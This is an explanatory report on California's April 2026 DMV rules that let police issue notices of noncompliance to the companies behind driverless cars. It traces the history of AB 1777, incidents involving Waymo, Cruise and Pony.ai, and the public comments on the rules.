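# California's 2026 rules letting police cite driverless cars for traffic violations

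## What was adopted, and the background needed to follow it

On April 28, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state agency that licenses drivers and registers cars, adopted new regulations for autonomous vehicles. Starting on July 1, 2026, the regulations let police cite the company behind a driverless car when the car breaks traffic law. The press calls the citation a ticket, but its legal name is a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Section 228.42 of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the notice a start date, a form and deadlines, but no set fine. The company must give the notice to the DMV, and any force the notice has comes from the DMV's control of the permit that the company needs for its cars to drive themselves on California roads.

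The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), dated April 28, says the rules were approved "today". Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026), published April 29, also puts the adoption on Tuesday, April 28. Some reports give the date as April 29, probably because that was the day the news ran.

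The notice is one part of a large package of rules. The DMV also lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which opened the state to driverless freight. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, or the locations, speeds or weather in which its cars operate, without suspending its permit. Part of the package, including the notice, carries out AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024.

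### How police ticket a human driver

An officer who sees someone run a red light in California stops the car, identifies the driver and writes a "notice to appear", which lists the offense and a date by which the driver must deal with it in court. By signing the notice, the driver promises to appear but does not admit guilt, and in return the officer lets the driver go. Most people pay the fine without seeing a judge, though anyone can contest the charge.

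A ticketed driver faces points as well as a fine. After a conviction (paying the fine counts as one), the court reports the offense to the DMV, which adds one point to the driver's record for most moving violations and two for serious ones such as reckless or drunk driving. Under the state's Vehicle Code, a driver who collects four points in a year, six in two years or eight in three is presumed to be a "negligent operator", and the DMV can suspend or revoke their license.

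These steps assume a human driver who can sign the promise and lose a licence, but a notice of noncompliance requires no such driver. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper by staff of the legislature's lower house for a June 2026 hearing, compares the consequences. A human's ticket brings financial penalties and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. The staff found no specified penalty for a notice and thought it unclear what the DMV would do on receiving one.

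Cities never needed new rules to give a driverless car a parking ticket, because a parking violation attaches to the vehicle rather than to a driver, as a moving violation does. The officer leaves the ticket on the windshield, the registered owner owes the penalty no matter who parked the car, and nobody gets a point on their driving record. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that on November 10, 2026, a camera in San Francisco recorded a robotaxi from Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the business, driving with a city parking ticket still on its windshield.

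Under the adopted text, the notice covers any alleged violation of the Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it, that an officer observes while the car is driving itself. This is broader than the DMV's April announcement, which described the notice as a response to moving violations. The notice still matters most for moving violations, because the older system already worked for parking.

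### Which cars count, and who answers for them

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and California law uses this scale. At level 2, the car can steer and hold its speed at the same time, as with General Motors' Super Cruise, but a human has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when it signals. At level 4, the car needs no human as long as it stays within set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are an example. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none is on sale.

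Legally, an autonomous vehicle (AV) is one that can drive itself without a person controlling or monitoring it, which means level 3 or higher. The 2024 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), expressly excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids that cannot drive the car unless a human controls or monitors it. A driver who speeds while using Super Cruise therefore gets an ordinary ticket. The DMV may classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage, so a company cannot change its product's classification by giving it a bolder or more modest name.

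Tesla carries paying passengers in California under a charter-party permit, the kind a limousine firm holds, and its service falls outside the state's AV programs. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, a newsletter piece from August 2026, quoted a state official, Pat Tsen, as saying that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in California.

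The company responsible for an AV is its "manufacturer", which AB 1777 defines as whoever builds a vehicle with autonomous technology or adds the technology to a vehicle that someone else built. Waymo buys vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and fits them with its own computers and sensors, so Waymo, not Zeekr, is the manufacturer. The rider is not responsible either. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the definitions for the whole package, defines a passenger as someone who may summon the car or enter a destination but has no role in operating it.

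A manufacturer needs a permit from the DMV, and there are three kinds:

- A drivered testing permit allows tests with a trained driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
- A driverless testing permit allows tests with nobody in that seat. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not charge them or take any other payment for the ride.
- A deployment permit allows driving outside a test program, which in practice means offering the car or the ride to the public.

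The 2026 rules newly require a company to complete these steps in order. At each testing stage, it must log at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. An applicant for deployment must also describe its "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Each driverless or deployment permit is tied to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which the car may drive itself. The manufacturer proposes the domain when it applies to deploy, and certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. Domains vary widely. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), Mercedes-Benz had permission in March 2025 to deploy a level 3 system on certain freeways, by day, at up to 40 miles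 per hour. Waymo's entry covered large parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles at all hours, in all weather and at all speeds.

### Who regulates what

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines and other charter carriers, decides whether a company may sell rides in that car. To sell driverless rides, a company must already hold a DMV deployment permit and must then meet the CPUC's requirements for insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan covers how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, and what happens if someone threatens them.

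On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion, a much larger operational design domain in Northern and Southern California. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026, and the CPUC approved the application on August 14 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

San Diego's transit agency had objected because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there at all. CPUC staff dismissed the protest without ruling on its merits. They wrote that whether the cars drive safely was a question for the DMV, and that local control belonged in the commission's general rulemaking. Waymo pointed out that the commission had already declined to give cities a veto, because a veto would produce a patchwork of local rules.

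Cities can write local traffic ordinances within the limits of the Vehicle Code and enforce parking, and their emergency officials can order AVs out of a danger zone. They cannot grant or refuse a robotaxi company permission to operate. But any "peace officer", which includes city police, sheriff's deputies and the highway patrol, can now use a notice of noncompliance to bring what they saw on the street to the attention of the agency that controls the permit.

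The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency responsible for vehicle design and recalls. It sets the safety standards that a car must meet before anyone can sell it, investigates defects and collects crash reports from AV companies. AB 1777 acknowledges that NHTSA's regulations prevail over the state's AV law where the two conflict, but a company with federal clearance still needs a state permit. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA exempted the vehicle built by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from certain federal standards, which allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 a year into commercial service. Road to Autonomy noted in August that Zoox still had no authority to charge for rides in California, and its San Francisco rides were free.

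### How much driverless driving California has

Counts of permit holders are less tidy than one would expect. The Assembly's staff reported in June 2026 that 36 companies could test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and that six had received permits to test without one. On deployment they contradicted themselves. They wrote that three companies had received a permit to deploy without a human driver and that one had a permit for a level 3 car, then that "one or two companies currently have a deployment permit", and in the next paragraph that Waymo was the only holder. (The same paper has police issuing notices from January 1, 2026, six months too early, so its details need checking.)

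The DMV's March 2025 list shows three deployment permits. Waymo and the delivery-robot developer Nuro held permits for driverless vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz held one for its level 3 system. The staff's three driverless companies are probably Waymo, Nuro and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that lost its permit after a crash in 2023. It is uncertain whether Nuro's and Mercedes-Benz's permits were still in effect in mid-2026, but this makes little difference to the volume of traffic because only Waymo sells driverless rides in the state.

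Mileage figures need similar care, because test driving and commercial driving appear in separate reports. In February, the DMV publicized a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 30, 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the newest data on Waymo's commercial service, which come from the company's CPUC filings for July to September 2026. In those three months Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, nearly double the figure for a year earlier and more than three times the DMV's twelve-month total for all companies' test cars.

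Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the quarter. September was its busiest month yet in the state, with 1,528,823 rides, or about 51,000 a day. Rides have grown more slowly than driving, though. The quarter's ride total was 3% below the previous quarter's, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Miles are the better measure for traffic enforcement, since an empty car can also run a red light. Waymo's remote operations staff helped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every hundred rides.

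Waymo does not publish a running count of its cars. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cited figures Bloomberg had gathered by September 1, which showed more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and dozens in San Diego. That makes well over 2,000 in California, more than half of Waymo's national fleet. Herger also reported 1.4 million rides a month for the Bay Area alone. If the CPUC data are correct, that figure is too high, because the whole state averaged slightly less than that over the summer. It is probably the statewide number, mislabeled.

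The fleet is likely to grow a good deal. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relayed an October Semafor report that Waymo plans to expand from roughly 4,000 cars nationally to 20,000 by the end of 2027. The area for which Waymo reports to the CPUC has already grown from five counties to 18. But the company is opening service there gradually, and in November the DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

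Other, much smaller companies are now present too. Hall (2026) reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that Zoox began driverless operation there in November, with its own employees as the first riders. In August the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

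## From the first permits to the law that created the notice, 2012 to 2024

California began regulating self-driving cars in 2012, when the legislature passed SB 1298, a bill by state senator Alex Padilla. Companies could test the cars on public roads with a licensed driver at the wheel if they carried $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond. Any use beyond that needed the DMV's approval, and the legislature gave the DMV until January 1, 2015, to write the rules for it.

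The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered only testing with a driver. A second set, which took effect on April 2, 2018, allowed cars with nobody in the driver's seat to be tested and deployed. According to the California State Assembly staff, the 2018 rules required test drivers to have three years' driving experience, no more than one point on their record, and no drunk driving in the past ten years. To approve the deployment of driverless cars, which have no such record, the DMV relied on the manufacturer's certification that its cars could obey all the rules of the road.

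Manufacturers also had to write a "law enforcement interaction plan". According to a state Senate analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), the plan explained how police could reach the company's remote staff, recognize that a car was driving itself, and get it off the road. It did not cover what to do about a traffic violation.

If a manufacturer broke the rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV also knew little about the companies with the most cars on the road. A company with a testing permit had ten days to report any crash that caused injury or property damage, and had to report each year how often its cars had dropped out of self-driving mode. Companies with deployment permits did not have to file either report.

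### Why police could not write the ticket

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told its officers in a directive that they could pull over an AV for a moving or equipment violation, as they would any other car. They were to keep their forward-facing emergency lights on until the stop was over, so that the AV would not mistake the police car for one trying to pass. If a safety driver was on board, the officer could cite that person. If the car was empty, section 40001 of the Vehicle Code let the officer cite the registered owner in absentia for mechanical or registration violations. But officers could not "at this time" issue a citation for a moving violation by a car in driverless mode.

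An officer could therefore ticket a robotaxi's owner for a broken tail light, but not when the car ran a red light. Tickets for broken lights and parking violations are issued against the vehicle, but a ticket for running a red light needs a driver to sign it. According to the Senate analysis, there is no "driver" to cite when an AV fails to stop at a stop sign.

NBC Los Angeles' *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws* stated that police could write traffic tickets only if the car had an actual driver. It quoted a memo in which San Francisco's police chief, Bill Scott, wrote that technology can move "faster than legislation or regulations can adapt". Mission Local (2024) described the requirement to hand the ticket to a human driver as a loophole.

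None of these accounts points to a statute that forbade ticketing a driverless car. The police had concluded that they had no procedure for it, which is a weaker claim than saying the cars were immune. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, still left open whether San Francisco's police could issue such a citation, and to whom. The practical result was the same as immunity, because officers would not write a ticket without knowing whom to name on it.

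### The definition of "operator"

Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which covers AVs, defines the "operator" of an AV as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Even an empty car therefore has an operator in law, and one might expect a ticket to name that operator.

The definition applies only "for purposes of this division", the part of the Vehicle Code on AVs. The ordinary traffic offenses and the procedure for ticketing people are in other parts. Within the division, the term appears mostly in engineering requirements. For instance, the operator must have easy access to the switch that turns the self-driving system on and off, and the car must alert the operator if the system fails. Nothing in the section makes the operator responsible for the car's traffic violations.

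It is also hard to say who "causes the autonomous technology to engage" in a robotaxi. It could be the technician who starts the car at the depot, the employee who dispatches it, the rider who presses a button to start the trip, or the company itself. Ticketing the technician would make little sense if the car ran a red light hours later. The company is a more sensible candidate, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since the same section uses "person" to cover companies when it defines a manufacturer. But nobody appears to have tried that argument on a traffic ticket. The Assembly committee's staff took their definitions of "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous technology" from section 38750, but did not mention "operator" and left open the question of whom to cite. The legislature eventually avoided the problem with AB 1777, which left the definition of "operator" unchanged and gave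 the manufacturer the duty to deal with the notice.

### Stalled cars, Pony.ai and Cruise

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for several minutes and others for hours. Callers also reported cars that signaled one way and moved the other, and drivers who drove onto the sidewalk to get around a stalled AV. The authority thought the calls were only a fraction of the stoppages, since most came late at night when few people were about. The reported cases clustered downtown, on bus and bike routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. The city had an interest in making the problem look large, but the DMV had no figures of its own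 to compare with the letter's account, because its reporting rules didn't cover deployed cars.

Encounters with emergency crews caused the most anger. On February 9, 2023, a Waymo nearly drove over a hose that firefighters were using on an explosion and fire in the Sunset District, while a police officer shouted at it to stay where it was. In June, a car from Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time, stopped in the middle of a road and blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. The Assembly committee's staff also mentioned AVs that had driven away from officers who had stopped them. (Not every stalled car was the software's fault. In 2023, activists were disabling AVs by putting traffic cones on their hoods.)

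By then the DMV had already used its power over permits against Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer. In October 2021, one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA traced the crash to the car's diagnostic software, which had mistaken a tiny rounding error for an error in the car's estimated position and shut down the self-driving system. The car crashed within two and a half seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three cars affected, which NHTSA considered sufficient. According to Assembly staff, the DMV took away the company's permit and did not let it test again until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver.

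That account comes from the same paper that misdates the start of the notices, so it may also contain errors. The order of events is hard to follow, because the staff wrote that the DMV "revoked" the permit in 2021, then that it suspended the permit "again" over a problem with test drivers. The case still shows how blunt the DMV's power was, since the agency kept the company's driverless cars off the road for a year or more over a software error that the company fixed promptly.

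The DMV was at first more lenient with Cruise. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed the company to run a commercial service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had frozen at intersections, got in the way of emergency crews, and collided with a fire truck that had its emergency lights on. Cruise had certified that its cars could obey every rule of the road, which includes yielding to a fire truck, so the DMV arguably had grounds to act against its permit. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, a cut the DMV had no power to order.

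The arrangement lasted less than two months. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, at Fifth and Market Streets, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. The California DMV (2023), in its order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit, placed her in the crosswalk, while the Senate analysis describes her as jaywalking. Both could be true if she was crossing against the light. Cruise later settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

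On October 24, the California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing, effective immediately, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The Assembly's 2026 paper and a 2024 Assembly appropriations analysis both incorrectly say that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit.

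After the suspension, Cruise never regained permission to run cars in California without a human driver. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for Super Cruise.

The DMV's grounds for the suspension included that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public operation, that Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to Assembly staff, the allegation was that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash and paused it before the dragging began. It is hard to know what the DMV would have done if Cruise had played the whole video. Assembly staff later wrote that the DMV had been "extremely reluctant" to suspend or revoke permits unless a company withheld information from it.

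A traffic ticket would have made little difference in these cases. A human driver was most at fault in the October crash, Pony.ai's problem was a software bug, and a fine would not have moved a stalled car. San Francisco's officials lacked a way to move a car out of the road, data on how often such incidents happened, and a regulator able to do something between a phone call and a ban. The inability to ticket driverless cars was the easiest part of the problem to explain to voters, but the bill that followed addressed all of it.

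### What AB 1777 first asked for

Phil Ting, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the Assembly, introduced AB 1777 on January 3, 2024. That month, San Francisco sued the state over the CPUC's permits for driverless cars. In a press release that Publicnow (2024) carried in August, Ting said he had ridden in an AV and found it safe.

The first version was a statement of intent that, if a driverless car broke the law, the state should assess fines and points against that individual car, as it does against a human driver, and the permit holder should pay the fines. Ting then added details, many of which legislators later removed. CalMatters reproduces the successive versions, and LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) shows the May version with the deleted April text beneath it.

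| Version | After a traffic violation | Reports to the DMV | Other enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 (intent only) | Fines and points, as for a human driver | DMV and CPUC to publish data | None |
| March 21 | Police cite the manufacturer for infractions by a car with no human operator | Quarterly, open to the public | DMV may restrict area, hours, road type, speed or weather; highway patrol checks response to sirens |
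| April 16 | Police cite the manufacturer whenever the car was driving itself; 60 days after a conviction to fix a software error | Crashes within five days; mileage and stalled cars quarterly | DMV may impose the same restrictions; a body chosen by the DMV checks response to sirens |
| May 16 | As in April | As in April | None |
| August 23 (final) | Police issue a notice of noncompliance | The notice itself, normally within 72 hours | None |

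The April text of the bill would have changed who was responsible even in cars with a person on board. Under the police directive, a safety driver could get the ticket for the software's mistake. Under the bill, the manufacturer would get the ticket if the car was driving itself, and the person on board only if they were driving.

The first detailed version of the bill had already dropped points, and the Assembly committee's staff explained the difficulty with them. Points count toward a suspension and raise a driver's insurance premiums, and it was unclear how either consequence would apply to a car. (Treating a fleet of hundreds of cars as one driver would be no easier, since the fleet could collect four points in a week even if its cars drove no worse than the average person.) The staff also pointed out that, under self-certification, a manufacturer had sworn that its cars could follow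 every rule of the road, so any valid ticket was, in theory, evidence that it had breached its permit.

On May 16, the Assembly's appropriations committee then approved a version of the bill without the siren check or the DMV's power to impose partial restrictions. The April analysis had called the existing system "all-or-nothing" and suggested adding a limit on fleet size, which Cruise had accepted voluntarily. The record includes no reason for the changes, though cost was probably a factor. The DMV had estimated that the siren check alone would require $700,000 a year for engineers and consultants, in addition to $1.25 million for a computer system to handle the companies' reports and $350,000 a year to run it. The account that would fund this work was heading for insolvency. The Assembly passed the amended bill on May 21 by 72 votes to none.

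The Senate removed the reporting duties from AB 1777, along with the 60-day deadline to fix software errors. A second bill may partly explain why the reporting duties were dropped. AB 3061, by Matt Haney, another San Francisco Democrat, dealt entirely with incident reporting (LegiPlex, *Assembly Bill No. 3061*, 2024) and gave the DMV power to penalize companies that did not comply. The Assembly committee had urged the two authors to reconcile their data requirements, so legislators may have felt that AB 1777 did not need its own. But AB 3061 apparently never took effect, since deployed cars remained outside the DMV's crash-reporting rules until 2026. By August, the DMV expected AB 1777 to have a one-time cost of about $115,000 for the department.

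### How the ticket became a notice

Until late August, the bill let police cite the manufacturer. An objection from the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, ended this. Jasperson (2024) first opposed the bill on the council's behalf and then withdrew the opposition, in a pair of letters titled *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*.

In its letter of August 2, the council called the use of traffic court "not operationally viable". It argued that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. When someone ignores a ticket, the court adds fines and eventually turns to wage garnishment, tax intercepts, bank levies or a license suspension, and it was unclear how these would work against a manufacturer. If a company never received a ticket, or ignored it, the unpaid fine would remain on the court's books. The council also argued on safety grounds that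 a car that breaks traffic law is malfunctioning, and that it might repeat the mistake because a court case is a slow way to alert the manufacturer. The council wanted the DMV to handle the matter administratively.

The argument about delay is the stronger of the two. Companies have bank accounts, and a robotaxi company that depends on a state permit is easier to find than most drivers. The council, which was more worried about ordinary cars with some autonomous features, conceded that the DMV probably had good contact information for makers of fully autonomous cars. But a software fault can affect every car in a fleet, and a system that reveals it only after months of court dates doesn't protect people on the road in the meantime.

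In January, Ting's bill had proposed fining the companies and giving them points. On August 23, he replaced the citation with the notice of noncompliance. According to a Senate analysis, the change came "at the request of the Administration", meaning Governor Gavin Newsom's. Ting told Mission Local that he had consulted the Judicial Council and the highway patrol, and that billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business. Human drivers fear points, he argued, but no number of points would put Waymo out of business. He wanted the DMV to get the data. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said.

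Newsom's record probably influenced the decision too. In 2023 he vetoed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks, and in 2024 he vetoed its successor, AB 2286. In the second veto message, which appears in the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he cited the DMV's decade of regulating AVs and the new rules it was drafting. He evidently preferred to leave the details of AV policy to the DMV. A bill that created a notice and left its consequences to DMV rulemaking suited that preference much better than one that wrote penalties into law.

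After the amendment, most of the bill's opponents dropped off the list, and labor and consumer groups took their place. On August 12, the opponents were Tesla, the truck developers Kodiak, Gatik and Waabi, the California Trucking Association, the AV industry's trade group and the Judicial Council. Tesla had complained in the spring that the bill would create a second set of road rules and equipment requirements, with unknown cybersecurity risks. By August 29, only the trade group remained from that list. The other opponents were now the state labor federation, two transport unions, the California Professional Firefighters, the Consumer Federation of California and the Teamsters, who represent commercial drivers and had opposed an earlier version as too weak. The Consumer Attorneys of California had also switched from support to opposition. San Francisco's city government, fire department,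 transit agency and taxi drivers still supported the bill.

The Teamsters wrote that the new text took the state "significantly backwards". They pointed out that a person who drives on the wrong side of a divided road can face a criminal charge, but an officer who saw an AV do it could only issue a notice. That same weekend, someone had filmed a Waymo driving the wrong way in San Francisco. Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors and a longtime critic of the robotaxi companies, was also disappointed, but he thought even a report to the DMV would reveal information the industry was keeping secret.

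Legislative staff of both houses pointed out that the amended bill did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass one on to the DMV, how a company could contest a notice, or whether the public could see the notices. The Assembly's staff suggested that the DMV give itself powers short of suspension, such as limiting speed, hours or fleet size, and that it ask the legislature for authority to fine companies. The DMV adopted limits of that kind in the 2026 rules.

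The bill had far fewer votes to spare than in the spring. The Senate passed it on August 30 by 23 to 9, when it needed 21. The next day the Assembly, where nobody had voted no in May, accepted the Senate's changes by 41 to 1. That was the minimum needed in the 80-member chamber, where nearly half the members had abstained or were absent.

Newsom signed AB 1777 on September 27, 2024. (AGORA's copy of the law mistakenly gives September 7.) The new duties toward emergency crews, which had caused far less argument than the notice, were to start on July 1, 2026. The notice could take effect only after the DMV issued regulations for it, and the legislature set no deadline for those.

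## How the DMV wrote the rules, August 2024 to April 2026

The DMV published its first draft of the new rules on August 30, 2024, the day the state Senate passed AB 1777 and four weeks before Newsom signed it. The agency was already rewriting its AV rules, so the notice of noncompliance became part of that rewrite. It held a workshop on October 14, worked on the text for six more months, and issued a formal proposal on April 25, 2025.

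From then on, the DMV had to follow the state's rulemaking procedure. An agency must give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposal and at least 15 days on each substantial revision, and it must answer objections in writing. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) contains those answers and the reason for each change.

The DMV received 80 written comments on the proposal, and 30 people spoke at a hearing in San Francisco on June 10, 2025. Twenty-eight of the speakers represented companies or business groups, including five from Volkswagen. The other two were from Contra Costa County's transportation authority and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) mentions privacy and consumer advocates among those who attended, but none appear on the list of speakers.

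The letters came from a wider group, including the Teamsters, other transport unions and a highway patrol lieutenant. San Francisco's police department, fire department and transport agency sent a joint letter. More than 20 members of the public wrote only to say they opposed the rules. The DMV did not respond individually to them or to the general letters of support.

The DMV then revised the text twice. It took comments on the first revision from December 3 to 18, 2025, and those comments persuaded it to make further changes, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026). It took comments on the second revision from January 21 to February 5, 2026. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations for clarity and legal authority, approved the rules on April 28.

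### The San Bruno stop

In September 2025, while the DMV was working through the first round of comments, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, a small city south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped the car, found nobody inside, told the company about the mistake and let the car go. The department wrote on Facebook that it could not write a ticket because its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". The stop is the best-known example of police being unable to ticket a driverless car.

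The post spread widely, but it did not lead to the rule, because the DMV's proposal already included the notice. Police also did not need a new form to reach Waymo. The officers who made the stop told the company about the U-turn, but nobody was required to tell the DMV.

### What the DMV changed in the notice

Under the April 2025 proposal, a company had to send a notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review. The clock started when the officer issued the notice, although the proposal did not explain how the notice would reach the company. Waymo pointed out that the mail could use up much of that time, and other companies made the same argument. The DMV agreed, and the clock now starts when the company receives the notice. (Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarized this as a duty to "respond within 72 hours", but the company only has to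 pass the notice on.)

The DMV also added instructions for delivering the notice. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it where the car's registration and insurance papers are, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who did not stop the car can mail the notice. Companies must now include a postal address in their first responder interaction plan, which replaced the law enforcement interaction plan of 2018.

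Tesla objected that too many kinds of official count as a "peace officer", and wanted the DMV to limit the power to trained law enforcement. The DMV kept the definition but required officers who stop an AV to state their name and department, and to follow the Vehicle Code section that requires police to explain the reason for a stop before questioning anyone. (With an empty car, the officer would presumably explain it to the company's remote staff.) The DMV told Tesla that this would ensure "trained officers" conducted the stops, but it is hard to see how giving a name would do that.

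The DMV made some of its edits to the form to help officers. The draft had a box for a "Fall Back Ready User", the engineering term for the person at the wheel of a level 3 car. The DMV changed this to "Human Driver". Officers must also record the road and the GPS coordinates so the DMV can tell exactly where the violation happened.

The DMV deleted a subsection that linked the notice to its power to restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. Waymo called the subsection redundant, and the DMV agreed because other sections already give the department those powers. The deletion probably changed nothing in law, but someone who reads only the section on notices will not learn that a notice can have any consequence.

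### What the DMV refused

Nuro wanted police to send each notice electronically to both the company and the DMV, and Volkswagen wanted police rather than carmakers to report violations by privately owned cars. The DMV correctly told Volkswagen that AB 1777 makes the manufacturer responsible for submitting the notice, but it did not suggest that the law stops police from sending the DMV a copy too. The DMV's rule requires police to send one when they mail a notice without having stopped the car.

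If an officer sees a robotaxi run a red light and mails the notice, the DMV gets its own copy, but if the officer stops the car and leaves the notice inside, the DMV depends on the company to forward it. The DMV also accepted that a company does not have to report a notice it never receives, though the company must keep its contact details accurate and the place for leaving notices accessible.

This could be a bigger problem for privately owned level 3 cars than for robotaxis. Volkswagen asked for an exemption because a carmaker has limited access to data from a customer's car. The DMV refused, saying carmakers must report notices "when they receive them". But if an officer leaves a notice with the registration papers in a private car, the notice goes to the owner, who may not pass it on to the carmaker.

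Nuro also asked for a formal way to dispute a notice. The DMV answered that companies could continue to meet with it and give it more information. Under the form's wording, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can still contest what happened. This gives companies less than a court hearing would, but a notice carries no fine.

Waymo supported the general approach to enforcement but worried about how quickly it could appeal if the DMV took immediate action against its permit. It suggested a hearing within 10 to 15 days and a decision within five days after that, citing federal aviation and rail regulators as models. The DMV did not adopt these deadlines. It kept its hearing procedures from 2018, which it considered fair enough.

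Other commenters wanted stricter rules. Two members of the public proposed a "strike system" in which the DMV would record close calls that the car should have avoided, and a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing before the agency and lawmakers, and possible suspension. The DMV rejected this as a "driver centric enforcement model" and said it preferred to judge the whole driving system from its safety case and operating data rather than act after a fixed number of incidents.

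A three-strikes rule would have the same flaw as the points in the first version of AB 1777, because a large fleet would soon reach the limit. A limit per million miles would avoid that problem. The DMV rejected all numerical limits, so it can act after a single serious violation but doesn't have to act even after a hundred minor ones.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a national safety group, asked the DMV to make AV violations public and to use evidence from automated enforcement, such as red-light cameras. The DMV agreed that AVs must obey traffic law and noted that police could now issue notices and the department could investigate substantiated reports. It did not promise to publish the violations or say whether it would use camera evidence.

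A few companies saw the notices as a useful source of data. Daimler Truck suggested that the DMV could rely on notices, safety cases and federal crash reports instead of monthly reports on hard braking and on how often the self-driving system switched off. Volkswagen listed traffic violations among the measures it considered more informative than the old reports. Notices alone would be a poor substitute because they record only what an officer saw and chose to write up.

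### The blackout of December 20, 2025

Two days after the December comment period closed, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. With so many signals out, requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

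Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The blackout was a much better argument for the half of AB 1777 that sets out companies' duties to emergency crews than for its citation rules. A citation would not have cleared the road during the blackout or moved the stalled cars in 2023.

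### Phone calls, voice links and closed zones

Since July 1, 2026, companies with driverless cars have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so a firefighter standing next to it can talk to the company's remote staff. The staff must be able to immobilize the car and follow the firefighter's directions.

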